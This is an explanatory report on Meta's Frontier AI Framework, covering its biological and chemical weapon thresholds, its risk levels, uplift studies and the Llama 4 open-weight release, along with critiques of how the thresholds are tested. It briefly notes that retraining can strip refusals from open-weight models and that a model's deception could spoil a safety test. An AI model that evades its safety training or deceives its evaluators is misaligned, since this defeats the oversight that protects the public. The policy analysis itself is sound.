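# Outside assessments of Meta's biological risk thresholds and the Llama 4 release

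## What is Meta's Frontier AI Framework, and why was it written?

Meta's Frontier AI Framework is a policy that sets out when the company would refuse to release an AI model and when it would stop building one. Meta (2025) published it on 3 February 2025 and limited it to two kinds of danger: cyberattacks and online fraud on a catastrophic scale, and the spread of biological and chemical weapons. Under its three risk levels, Meta stops developing a "critical" model if it cannot reduce the risk, keeps a "high" one in-house, and may release a "moderate" one. Outside analysts have doubted whether testing before release could ever place a model at the "critical" level. Two months after publishing the policy, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It was the first major release against which anyone could check the policy.

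### Why open weights raise the stakes

A language model is essentially a long list of numbers, called weights, that training has tuned to turn a user's text into a useful reply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access (Fortune, 2026). Meta took a different approach with Llama, which it launched in February 2023. Llama models are open-weight, which means anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and modify them. Meta and much of the press call Llama "open source", but many people dispute that label.

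Open-weight models come with "no undo button", in the words of *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on how to govern them. If the developer of a hosted model finds out three months after launch that the model can guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure, the developer can filter the relevant questions, close the accounts of people who asked them, retrain the model or switch it off, and the change reaches every user at once. None of these steps affects copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

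Safeguards are also weaker for open-weight models. A content filter is usually a separate program that reads what goes into the model and what comes out, so a person who runs the model at home can leave it off. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse, is stored in the weights, but anyone who has them can train the model further until it stops refusing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore says that a worst-case risk assessment of an open-weight model has to cover what the model can do after malicious retraining. It also says open weights have benefits, including less concentrated power and more safety research.

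When a developer releases a model openly, the only decision that counts is therefore the one it makes before release. If a test wrongly clears a hosted model, the developer can stop the damage once someone notices the mistake, but it can do little about an open-weight model that is already out.

### Mitigations, red teaming and uplift

A mitigation is any measure meant to reduce a model's risk. Meta's examples in the framework are fine-tuning (further training, here to change how the model responds), filtering for misuse, screening against sanctions lists and blocking by region, and releasing in stages. Only the fine-tuning comes with the weights when somebody downloads them. In red teaming, testers play the attacker and try to get dangerous help from the model. Developers usually report some of their test results in a model card, a short document that describes a model's training, performance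 and safety testing.

The most important concept in Meta's thresholds is uplift, which is how much using a model improves a person's or group's performance of a task. A model may recite a lot of virology and still give no uplift, if the same person would have done equally well with a textbook. Researchers measure uplift with an uplift study, which compares the performance of a group given the model with that of a control group without it. In Meta's definition, the control group has "existing resources", which include textbooks, the internet and existing AI models.

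The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, and the difference was not significant. When the researchers pooled partial evidence from all five tasks, they estimated that AI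 raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

Results were very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks, all relevant to biosecurity, and found that those with AI were about four times as accurate. The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which the researchers had expert scores.

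So uplift depends on the task, the user, and what the control group is allowed to use. Both of these studies barred their control groups from using AI, whereas Meta's definition allows it, and that difference matters a great deal for the thresholds. The results also become outdated quickly. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 would add.

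### Safety frameworks and the promise made in Seoul

Meta's Frontier AI Framework is a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities or outcomes it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy of this kind appeared that September. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In most of them, the company names a level of dangerous capability, tests whether a model is getting near it, and promises tighter security and stronger safeguards if it is. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight, and Meta's had both.

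Meta had also promised to write a framework. It was one of sixteen organisations that signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a set of voluntary pledges that the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced on 21 May 2024. The other signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France.

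Under the pledges, each company had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it had chosen them, and give examples of situations that would cross them. It also had to describe what it would do when a model reached a threshold, and it committed not to develop or deploy the model at all if no mitigation could keep the risk below the threshold. Companies could base their thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards, the deployment setting or other factors, but it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Much of the later criticism of Meta's framework concerns whether Meta met that last condition.

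Meta published the framework a week before the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025. The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group that wants binding safety evaluations, commended the company for keeping its word but pointed out that neither the document's existence nor its timing was entirely Meta's choice.

### What the framework covers and leaves out

The framework applies only to Meta's most advanced models, but it defines them in two slightly different ways. The opening section describes them as forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. The appendix defines "frontier AI" as models that exceed those capabilities, which would exclude a Meta model that only matched its rivals. The framework does not resolve this inconsistency, but the Seoul pledges use the broader wording.

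For models in scope, Meta listed six catastrophic outcomes. Three concern computers: a fully automated attack that takes over a well-defended corporate network, automated discovery and exploitation of critical unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud large enough to do widespread economic damage. The other three concern weapons, and range from the spread of known, medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people of low or moderate skill, up to the development of new high-impact biological weapons by highly skilled groups.

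An outcome had to pass four tests to get on the list. Meta had to be able to trace a plausible causal path to it and simulate at least part of that path. The harm had to be catastrophic. The outcome had to be "net new", meaning that nobody could bring it about at that scale, at that cost or with that level of skill using existing tools. Its effects also had to be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta intended these tests to keep the list short so that it could concentrate on the most urgent catastrophes and not spread its effort over theoretical risks that its models might never pose.

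Meta's policy is narrower than those of most of its peers. METR's comparison shows that Google DeepMind covers misalignment (an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and harmful manipulation, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon cover AI that speeds up AI research. Several companies include radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta's framework treats automated AI research only as something that might strengthen a model's other capabilities, and deception only as something that might spoil a test. The Center for AI Policy immediately objected that Meta had confined itself to misuse by people when experts expected AI agents, systems that act with some independence, to be a major trend of the year. Meta has since accepted the substance of this objection, and its *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new section on loss of control.

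### A limit on open release?

Readers in February 2025 were more interested in the fact that Meta had written a list of outcomes than in the list itself. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had spent the previous year arguing for openness, and the company had now named conditions under which it would withhold a model. "I believe that open-source is necessary for a positive AI future," Zuckerberg wrote in a 2024 post that Fortune (2025) later quoted.

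Press coverage focused on this, as in the trade site IoT World Today's headline, *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems*. TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* contrasted the policy with Zuckerberg's stated wish to make artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) openly available to all. The Center for AI Policy called the policy a "refreshing concession" after Meta's long public campaign for open source.

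The framework is at least as much a defence of open release as a limit on it. Meta wrote there that "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem", arguing that people can better understand and trust a model they can inspect, and that outside experts can check the company's own risk assessment. In the accompanying blog post, which TechRadar quoted, Meta called open-sourcing AI "not optional". TechRadar also described all three risk levels as negative categories, which is misleading about the lowest, "moderate". Every model is rated moderate unless Meta finds that it gives significant uplift, and the framework says that Meta will release models at that level.

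How much the policy limited Meta therefore depended on how hard it would be for a model to move above that bottom level, and on who decided whether it had. A leadership team at Meta makes that decision, on the advice of the company's own reviewers. In February 2025, as the Center for AI Policy complained, no US law required Meta to follow its own framework. That has partly changed, because California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and comply with it.

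Meta has since become less enthusiastic about open weights but has not abandoned them. By April 2026, Alexandr Wang, who runs its AI work, had indicated that some of the largest new models would stay proprietary, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August the company released its Muse Glimmer model openly. In October it announced the more capable Muse Wonder without saying whether it would publish the weights (Constantin, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, 2026).

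The main events run as follows:

- 3 February 2025: Meta publishes the Frontier AI Framework.
- April 2025: Meta releases Llama 4 as an open-weight family. The reception is poor; a year on, Fortune (2026) recalled it as "widely panned as a dud".
- 24 September 2025: Meta publishes a preparedness report, its name for a document that gives catastrophic-risk test results and the reasons for a release decision. The model is Code World Model, which writes and analyses software. Song, Ney and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, find no frontier risk beyond what existing AI already poses, and Meta releases the weights.
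- 8 April 2026: Meta announces a rewritten policy under a new name. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces the 2025 text, with new wording for the thresholds and a commitment to publish a preparedness report for each frontier release, open or closed.

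## How do the biological and chemical thresholds work?

Meta's thresholds have three layers. The top layer is a catastrophic outcome, such as a class of weapon spreading to people who could not make it before. Each outcome has one or more threat scenarios, which describe how a given kind of actor could complete an essential part of the path to it. Each scenario has enabling capabilities, the abilities a model would need to make that scenario possible. Meta tests for the capabilities first, but a model's risk level depends on how much it contributes to the scenarios.

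### Three outcomes and five threat scenarios

In the February 2025 text (version 1.1), Meta numbered its chemical and biological outcomes CB 1 to CB 3. Together they have five threat scenarios, each with examples of enabling capabilities.

| Outcome | Threat scenario | Example enabling capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CB 1: known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons spread to actors of low and moderate skill | TS.1.1: small cells of these actors gain enough scientific and operational ability to succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows | Graduate-level knowledge of biology, biochemistry and chemistry; PhD-level proficiency in the relevant sub-specialty; summarising technical information for non-experts |
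| CB 1 | TS.1.2: small cells of these actors can consistently carry out relevant, complex wet-lab protocols | Reproducing complete protocols for complex biological experiments; interpreting scientific data such as images |
| CB 2: high-impact biological weapons, equivalent to known agents, spread to high-skilled actors | TS.2.1: a well-resourced, high-skill group can procure a high-impact agent and scale up its production | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant sub-specialty |
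| CB 2 | TS.2.2: a well-resourced, high-skill group can improve a medium-impact agent until it matches a high-impact one | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant sub-specialty; use of biodesign tools |
| CB 3: high-skilled actors develop high-impact biological weapons with novel capabilities | TS.3.1: a group with extensive resources can meaningfully speed up development of a novel agent with significant new capabilities | PhD-level proficiency in the relevant sub-specialty; use of biodesign tools |

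A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle real cells and chemicals. Biodesign tools are specialised programs for designing proteins and other biological parts.

CB 1 concerns the risk that people without much training could make existing types of weapons, and it is the only one of the three outcomes that covers chemical weapons. CB 2 concerns more damaging biological weapons in the hands of capable, well-funded groups, and CB 3 concerns biological weapons with effects that no known agent has. The CB 3 scenario is also the only one about speed. It requires the group to develop its agent meaningfully faster with help, even if it could eventually have developed it without any.

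Meta deliberately kept these descriptions general, withholding the steps within each scenario and the full list of enabling capabilities while it worked out how to balance transparency against security. Its appendix of definitions has no entry for "medium-impact" or "high-impact". Outsiders can therefore see what Meta is worried about but cannot reconstruct the tests from the published text.

### What gets an outcome onto the list

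An outcome has to meet all four of Meta's criteria, which are "plausible", "catastrophic", "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable".

Meta counts an outcome as "plausible" only if it can simulate part of the path to that outcome, because it wanted to base its decisions on evidence. This rule excludes any danger that nobody yet knows how to simulate, however serious.

"Catastrophic" means large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm, but the definition gives no number of deaths or dollars. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Meta, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) suggests that companies have in mind economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It also cites the UK's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than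 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.

A known weapon can still count as "net new" because the test also covers scale, cost and the kind of actor. In CB 1, the new element is that people with little skill could make the weapon, while in CB 3 it is the weapon itself.

The requirement that harm be "instantaneous or irremediable" excludes damage that builds up slowly enough for someone to correct it. Meta says it assesses other risks outside the framework.

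Meta can remove outcomes from the list if they no longer meet the criteria, and can add new ones if models develop unexpected abilities or new kinds of attackers appear.

### The three risk levels

Each level in Meta's 2025 table comes with an action and a security measure.

| Level | Contribution to a threat scenario | Action | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | Stop development | Only a small number of experts have access, with protection against hacking and theft |
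| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable any | Do not release; mitigate the risk to moderate | Only a core research team has access, with protection against hacking and theft |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release | Depends on the release strategy |

At the critical level, Meta promises protection against theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

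To be critical rather than high, a model must "uniquely" enable a scenario, which Meta defines to mean that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". A model that halved the time a group needed to produce an agent might be high, but it could not be critical if the group would have succeeded anyway. Analysts later questioned whether any test could show that a scenario depended on one model.

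If a model reached the critical threshold, Meta would pause development, try to reduce the risk to moderate, and bring in experts to look for remaining barriers to a catastrophe. Each scenario in the framework is an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, so Meta reasons that if a model cannot uniquely enable the scenario, that part of the path is still a barrier. But a group that gets through the scenario may still face other barriers. If the experts found any, Meta would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test the model again, and its rating could then drop to high. If they found none, the pause would last until Meta had adequate mitigations.

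For a model below the critical level, Meta also weighs the benefits when deciding how to develop and release it. Meta accepts that benefits are as hard to quantify as risks.

### From planning to a release decision

The procedure starts while Meta is planning a model. Staff set out the abilities they expect, the intended uses and the computing power required, and compare these with those of other models, both Meta's and other developers'. The comparable models form a "reference class", which Meta uses throughout development to judge whether the new model is performing as expected and which tests and mitigations it needs. If staff expect the model to go well beyond the current frontier, they look for new threats before training it.

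The next step is what Meta calls an "absence validation test", run on a first checkpoint, a version of the model saved partway through training. Testers check whether the model has all the enabling capabilities for each scenario, at a level that could make the scenario possible. If it falls short, training continues and Meta watches how the capabilities develop. Otherwise, Meta runs further evaluations to find out whether the model would actually enable the scenario.

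Meta uses these early results and the reference class to decide which models need deeper evaluation, which may include an uplift study. This is how it tells a high-risk model from a moderate-risk one. Red teaming begins once a model reaches certain levels of performance in relevant areas of chemistry and biology. Testers should give the model the tools an attacker could find, including scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through long tasks or act on its own. They may also consider what an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get into a laboratory or obtain restricted materials. Meta typically repeats its evaluations near the end of training.

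Staff then assess the residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigations are in place. The leadership team can ask for more testing, require more mitigations or approve the release.

Meta says in two footnotes that it has no fixed number for the two main judgements in this process. The first concerns how good a model must be at the enabling capabilities. Meta wrote that with current evaluations "it is not possible to define a fixed set of quantitative ...", so experts deliberate over the evidence. The second concerns uplift. Meta called the science of evaluation "not sufficiently robust as to provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift". It consults experts, including outside experts where appropriate, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment. Other companies have the same difficulty. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, points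 out that the Forum's members all describe the uplift that matters as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and then have to decide for themselves how much that is.

Meta's steps resemble three kinds of test in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). In a relative assessment, a developer compares a new model with models it has already evaluated, much as Meta does with its reference class. A bottleneck assessment, which is close to Meta's absence validation test, checks for abilities that experts think would remove a barrier to severe harm. In a threat simulation, people attempt a large part of a scenario with and without the model, as they would in an uplift study. The Forum presents these as a rough sequence, with the expensive simulations reserved for models that the cheaper tests cannot clear.

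Meta rated the risk of Code World Model, the coding model it released in 2025, mainly by comparing it with three capable open-weight models: Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick. Song and colleagues' tests covered CB 1 and CB 2, with a focus on biology, and used both public and private question sets. For one private set, experts wrote protocols for 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones, and the final test had 400 multiple-choice questions about those protocols. Code World Model never clearly beat the best of the other three, so Meta rated its risk moderate. The assessment was automated and included no uplift study. It also left out malicious retraining because Song and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, though they said they intended to explore this in future.

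### Meta's case for starting from outcomes

Meta mainly argues that thresholds based on outcomes stay useful longer than thresholds based on capabilities. A company that ties a threshold to a particular skill has to revise it when models acquire dangerous skills that nobody listed, or when a skill that once looked alarming proves harmless. The spread of biological weapons is worth preventing whichever skill makes it easier. Meta's 2026 rewrite gives this argument some support, because it left CB 1 and CB 3 almost unchanged and added chemical weapons to CB 2, while revising several of the underlying scenarios and capabilities. But the two versions are only fourteen months apart, and Meta reworded all three cyber outcomes at the same time.

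The second argument is that biological knowledge is dual-use. A model that understands viruses well can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. Restricting every model with PhD-level biology would hold back a great deal of useful research, even when the knowledge would make no difference to an attacker who lacked the practical skill, materials or laboratory. Meta wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk based on the presence of a particular capability alone". It therefore responds to a worrying capability with more tests, and restricts the model only if they show that it would help someone carry out a threat scenario.

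Starting from outcomes also helps Meta decide which abilities to test. A modern model has very many, and a list of them does not show which ones matter or in what combination. To write a threat scenario, Meta has to name an actor, a task and the current obstacles, and it can then test for those. In the blog post that announced the framework, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta also made the political argument that a "balanced approach to risk assessment that encourages innovation" would keep American AI competitive.

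In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that capability assessments are not enough by themselves and that thresholds should account for threat scenarios and their effects. They single out Meta as the company that grounds its thresholds in outcomes and scenarios. Their examples come from cybersecurity, but Meta applies the same method to biology. They also want thresholds to be quantitative, which Meta's are not.

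### How capability thresholds differ

Most other developers set capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), published four days after Meta's policy, explains why by comparing them with two alternatives. A company could base its thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Or it could set a maximum probability for a given harm, as aviation regulators do for catastrophic failures per flight hour. That would measure risk directly, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because capabilities are a better guide to danger than computing power and are easier to measure than risk.

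The Frontier Model Forum also thought that outcome-based thresholds might be a promising compromise, although Meta is a member, which gave the Forum reason to be polite. Its biosafety brief three months later gave the drawbacks of both kinds of threshold. Realistic and comprehensive threat scenarios are hard to define and evaluate. Capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds, but they reflect the eventual risk less directly.

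The two kinds of threshold are worded much more alike than their names suggest. Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's was the ability to help an actor with few resources significantly enough to make a mass casualty event substantially easier to cause. Both include an actor and a harm, as CB 1 does, and the Forum treats all three as slight variations on one threshold.

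In practice, Meta and Anthropic differ in what they require when a model shows a dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 report describes two thresholds that companies use in sequence. The first is an ability that could enable extreme harm if the company released the model without further safeguards. The second is whether the model is acceptable to release once safeguards are in place. Meta's enabling capabilities serve as the first threshold and its three risk levels as the second. A model that crosses Anthropic's capability threshold needs a default set of safeguards, whereas a model with all of Meta's enabling capabilities for a scenario needs further tests, and Meta can still rate it moderate if those tests find no significant uplift.

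### One model, step by step

Suppose Meta is planning an open-weight model that will know a great deal of biology but often miss the mistake that would make an experiment fail. Llama 4 Maverick had roughly this profile in tests by Song and colleagues. It scored 86.4% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of potentially hazardous knowledge, but 15.9% on BioLP-Bench, where a model has to find the error in a laboratory protocol. The gap somewhat overstates the difference in ability, because guessing among listed answers can raise a model's score on WMDP-Bio but not on BioLP-Bench, which is open-ended.

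At the planning stage, staff compare the hypothetical model with current open-weight models and expect it to match them. They see no need to look for new threats in advance.

The absence validation test is less straightforward. For the wet-lab scenario in CB 1 (TS.1.2), the model can reproduce a complete protocol, which is one of the capabilities Meta lists. But a novice who followed the protocol would get little help when something went wrong, so testers could reasonably decide that the model is not good enough to make the scenario possible. The workflow scenario (TS.1.1) is harder to rule out. The model has graduate-level knowledge and can summarise it for a beginner, so the result depends on whether "PhD-level proficiency" includes practical troubleshooting. If testers think book knowledge is enough, the model has every published capability and Meta has to evaluate it further. The production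 scenario in CB 2 (TS.2.1) depends on the same question, because PhD-level proficiency is the only example Meta gives for it. The other two scenarios are ruled out if we assume that the model cannot use biodesign tools.

If the testers decide that proficiency includes troubleshooting, the model lacks a capability that every remaining scenario needs, so it cannot be rated critical. It could still be rated high, because that rating only requires significant uplift towards a scenario, and a model that explains biology very well might take a novice much further than before.

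Meta could measure a new model's effect with an uplift study, in which volunteers with little training attempt harmless stand-in tasks. Half of them would use the new model, and the other half, the control group, would use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the control group completed 30% of the steps. If the group with the new model completed 33%, reviewers would probably see no significant uplift and rate the model moderate. If it completed 60%, they would probably rate the model high and Meta would keep it in-house. Meta has not said where between 33% and 60% the rating would change. The result would also depend on which AI models the control group could use, and analysts disagree about whether it should have any.

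Suppose the study's result is 33%. Staff check the residual risk, assuming that people who download the model may remove its safeguards, and find that it is still moderate. The leadership team could ask for more tests, but under the framework it can now approve the release.

This decision depends largely on the model's weak troubleshooting, and the Frontier Model Forum warns about relying on a missing ability in this way. Experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck, and the model may help an attacker in a way nobody tested. New tools may also supply the ability later, or an attacker may combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses. Anyone who downloaded the hypothetical model could pair it with a better troubleshooter, and Meta would have measured the effect only if its testers had tried the same combination before release.

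## Could testing ever place a model in the critical category?

Under the 2025 framework, testing could show that a model was critical, but only if no other model could do the same thing. Even then, Meta could avoid stopping development by finding a mitigation good enough for the release it planned, or another obstacle between the attacker and the catastrophe. When the framework came out, some readers concluded that Meta could easily avoid ever applying the "stop development" rule. Others argued that almost any useful model would trigger the rule as worded.

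### Two models of equal ability

In the framework's appendix, Meta describes a uniquely enabling model as "an essential controlling factor in a given outcome". The test is whether the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test, because it depends on whether something would have happened but for one particular cause.

The test gives a sensible answer when only one model is involved. Suppose a small group of novices cannot carry out a laboratory protocol with any existing tool but can do it with a new Meta model. That model is necessary. Now suppose another company releases a model that is just as good. The group could use either model if it lost access to the other, so neither is necessary. The novices are as dangerous as before, yet if both companies used Meta's definition, each could truthfully report that its own model was not critical.

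Courts have long faced the same problem, which legal scholars call overdetermination. Two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house. Either fire alone would have destroyed the house, so under a strict but-for test neither person caused the loss. Courts have generally held both people responsible anyway, often by asking whether each fire was a "substantial factor" in the damage. Meta's 2025 definition has no such alternative test, though Meta uses the similar phrase "substantially contribute" in much of its 2026 rewrite.

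The Center for AI Policy, in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), objected to the word "uniquely" three days after Meta published the policy. It thought the wording left unclear whether a model would count as critical if another model could enable the same scenario, or if a small group of human experts could design the weapon themselves.

As the Center feared, under the appendix a model is not unique if another model is equally capable. Whether the existence of human experts also keeps a model from being unique depends on the scenario. The CB 1 scenarios concern people of low or moderate skill, who gain nothing from the existence of experts unless an expert agrees to help them. In CB 2 the attackers are already highly skilled, and they would not need a model if they could produce the agent unaided.

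The Center for AI Policy also objected that a model must have "all" of the enabling capabilities for a scenario, so one that helped with a single important step would escape some mitigations. The objection is right about the critical level but not necessarily about the high level, which a model can reach by significantly improving performance on "key capabilities or tasks". Helping with one important step could be enough for that.

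Another gap in the wording seems to have attracted less attention. Meta's definition of critical covers only models that "uniquely" enable a threat scenario, but its definition of high excludes any model that enables one, uniquely or not. A model that enables a scenario which a rival's model also enables is therefore neither critical nor high. It can be moderate only if it gives no significant uplift, which depends on whether the rival's model counts among the attacker's existing resources. Read literally, the policy could allow Meta to release the second of two equally dangerous models, though Meta probably did not intend this, and sensible reviewers would read "uniquely" into the definition of high.

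The definition also has no time limit. The first model to reach a dangerous level of ability is unique when Meta tests it, but a competitor may match it a few months later. Reviewers could then argue that the scenario would have occurred later anyway. In practice, a model could be critical only while Meta led everyone else in the relevant skill, and a company that was usually a little behind might never have to apply the rule. Jackson and colleagues found that most safety frameworks use this kind of comparison, and they warn that it can lead companies to gradually treat intolerable risks as normal.

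### Can an experiment show that something would not happen?

Even with no rival model, it is hard to establish that a scenario "would not occur" without the new model. Suppose 20 teams of novices attempt a harmless stand-in task without it and all of them fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. To show that the rate was below 1%, Meta would need to test about 300 teams and see all of them fail. Reviewers therefore have to decide how low the success rate without the model must be before they treat the scenario as one that would not occur.

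People in real control groups sometimes succeed without AI. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, five of the 76 people who had only the internet completed all three core tasks. On the strictest reading, no AI model could be necessary for work that some novices can already do without one. Meta's wet-lab scenario (TS.1.2) avoids this difficulty because it requires small cells to be able to carry out the protocols "consistently", and five successes among 76 people is far from consistent. The workflow scenario (TS.1.1) doesn't mention consistency and requires only that the cells gain enough ability "to succeed".

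Tests can also miss an ability the model has. This is a central complaint of Collman, Rogero and Brewer in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that thinks advanced AI will probably end in disaster. They point out that an evaluation shows the least a model can do, since later users may get more out of it with better prompts or further training. They rewrote one of Meta's sentences to add what they thought it left out, which is that Meta acts on its thresholds only if test results indicate that a model may have reached them.

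Collman and colleagues make this criticism of five companies, but it matters especially for Meta's top level. To rate a model critical, Meta must conclude that the model *would* uniquely enable a scenario. A company that acted whenever it could not rule this out would need much less evidence. Meta lowers its requirement slightly by promising to pause development if a model "appears" to uniquely enable a scenario.

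### Would any saving of time or money count?

The opposite reading starts from the fact that people can already make some biological weapons, as the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States showed. Suppose, with invented figures, that producing some agent costs $2 million and that a new model would cut this to $1.5 million. A group with $1.6 million could then produce the agent only by using the model, so its attack would not occur without the model.

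The same argument works for time, staff or equipment. Any saving makes an attack possible for somebody who was just short of the resources required, so any significant uplift "uniquely enables" an attack within some budget or deadline. If that is right, no model would be rated high, because every model that gave significant uplift towards something people can already do would be critical. Meta would have to stop developing any such model unless it could mitigate the risk.

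The framework partly supports this reading. Its "net new" criterion takes cost into account, and every cyber scenario requires the attack to cost significantly less than black-market services or, in some cases, to take only a short time.

For most of the biological scenarios, however, the narrower reading fits the text better. The appendix refers to "a specified threat scenario", so reviewers should compare the model with the scenarios Meta has written down and cannot invent a new one for each possible budget. The published scenarios in CB 1 and CB 2 set no price or deadline, so a model that makes production cheaper for a well-resourced group that could already afford it has not enabled TS.2.1.

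Many possible results in these scenarios would also merit a "high" rating. If novices usually fail at the third step of a ten-step protocol, a model that takes them to the seventh has given significant uplift, but the scenario remains out of reach because they still cannot finish. Meta evidently meant "high" to cover cases like this, and a reading that leaves one of its three levels almost empty is probably wrong.

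CB 3 is different because its only scenario is that a group with extensive resources can "meaningfully accelerate" its development of a novel agent. A model that makes the whole project meaningfully faster enables that scenario, even if the group would eventually have succeeded without it. High would then cover only models that help a lot with part of the work without much shortening the whole project. So the argument that the high category merges into the critical one is close to correct for CB 3, and a model ahead of its rivals could reach critical more easily there than in CB 1 or CB 2. However, Meta has not published its full scenarios, and the internal versions may contain limits on cost or time that would change this.

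### Changing the planned deployment

Meta would stop development only if a model uniquely enables a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context". Meta lists three main kinds of release: closed deployment, where the model runs inside the company or its products; limited release, where a small set of trusted partners gets it; and full release, where Meta publishes it for anyone to use.

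Some early readers thought the stop condition would be easy to avoid because Meta chooses the deployment context. If a model is too dangerous to publish, Meta can propose to run it on its own servers behind filters. If the filters are not good enough for public use, it can propose to give the model to a few partners, or keep the hosted product and add mitigations that make the model safe but much less useful. Some form of deployment will nearly always have an acceptable level of risk, so development can continue.

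The framework's wording supports this argument. Meta promises to test a model under its "target release approach", so a model it intends to publish should undergo the tests appropriate to open weights. But the framework does not stop Meta from changing the target after seeing the results.

How bad this is depends on what the rule is for. Switching from open weights to a guarded service greatly reduces risk, and most critics of open release would welcome it. But if the rule is meant to prevent dangerous models from existing at all, it does much less, because employees could still misuse such a model and outsiders could still steal it.

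Meta is also inconsistent about whether mitigation affects a model's rating. In its table of risk levels, a model is critical only if it uniquely enables a scenario *and* Meta cannot mitigate the risk. In the text just above the table, a model is critical as soon as it uniquely enables a scenario, and Meta stops development if it then finds mitigation impossible. Both versions lead to the same decision about development, but they can give the model different ratings. Under the table's version, a model that could guide novices through a weapon scenario would never be rated critical if Meta had a good enough filter, and an outsider who saw only the final rating would not learn how dangerous the model was without the filter.

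### From critical to high

Meta can also lower a model's rating from critical to high if it finds further barriers to a catastrophe. It allows this because each scenario is only one part of the path to a catastrophe, so a model may enable a scenario without making the catastrophe possible.

Suppose Meta is building an open-weight model that is much better at laboratory troubleshooting than anything else available. It has all the enabling capabilities for TS.1.2, so Meta runs a full test of that scenario with harmless organisms. The figures and the new scenario, TS.1.3, are invented.

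| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario test | Of 20 novice teams with the model, 14 complete the work reliably; none of the 20 teams without it does. The model appears to uniquely enable TS.1.2. | Meta's experts judge the evidence, with outsiders where appropriate; senior decision-makers approve any finding about uplift |
| Pause | Meta pauses development. | The framework names nobody |
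| Mitigation | Staff add safety training and filters. Anyone who downloads the weights could remove both, so the risk stays above moderate. | Research or product teams and a wider group of reviewers assess the remaining risk |
| Search for barriers | A workshop concludes that a cell would also have to obtain a controlled material, which Meta has never tested. | Meta's experts, with outsiders where relevant |
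| Update | Meta adds the task of obtaining the material as TS.1.3. | The framework names nobody |
| New test | The model gives little help with TS.1.3. Meta moves it to high. | Experts and senior decision-makers, as in the scenario test |
| Restart | Development resumes, with access limited to a core research team. Meta does not release the model. | The framework names nobody for the restart; a leadership team decides on any later release |

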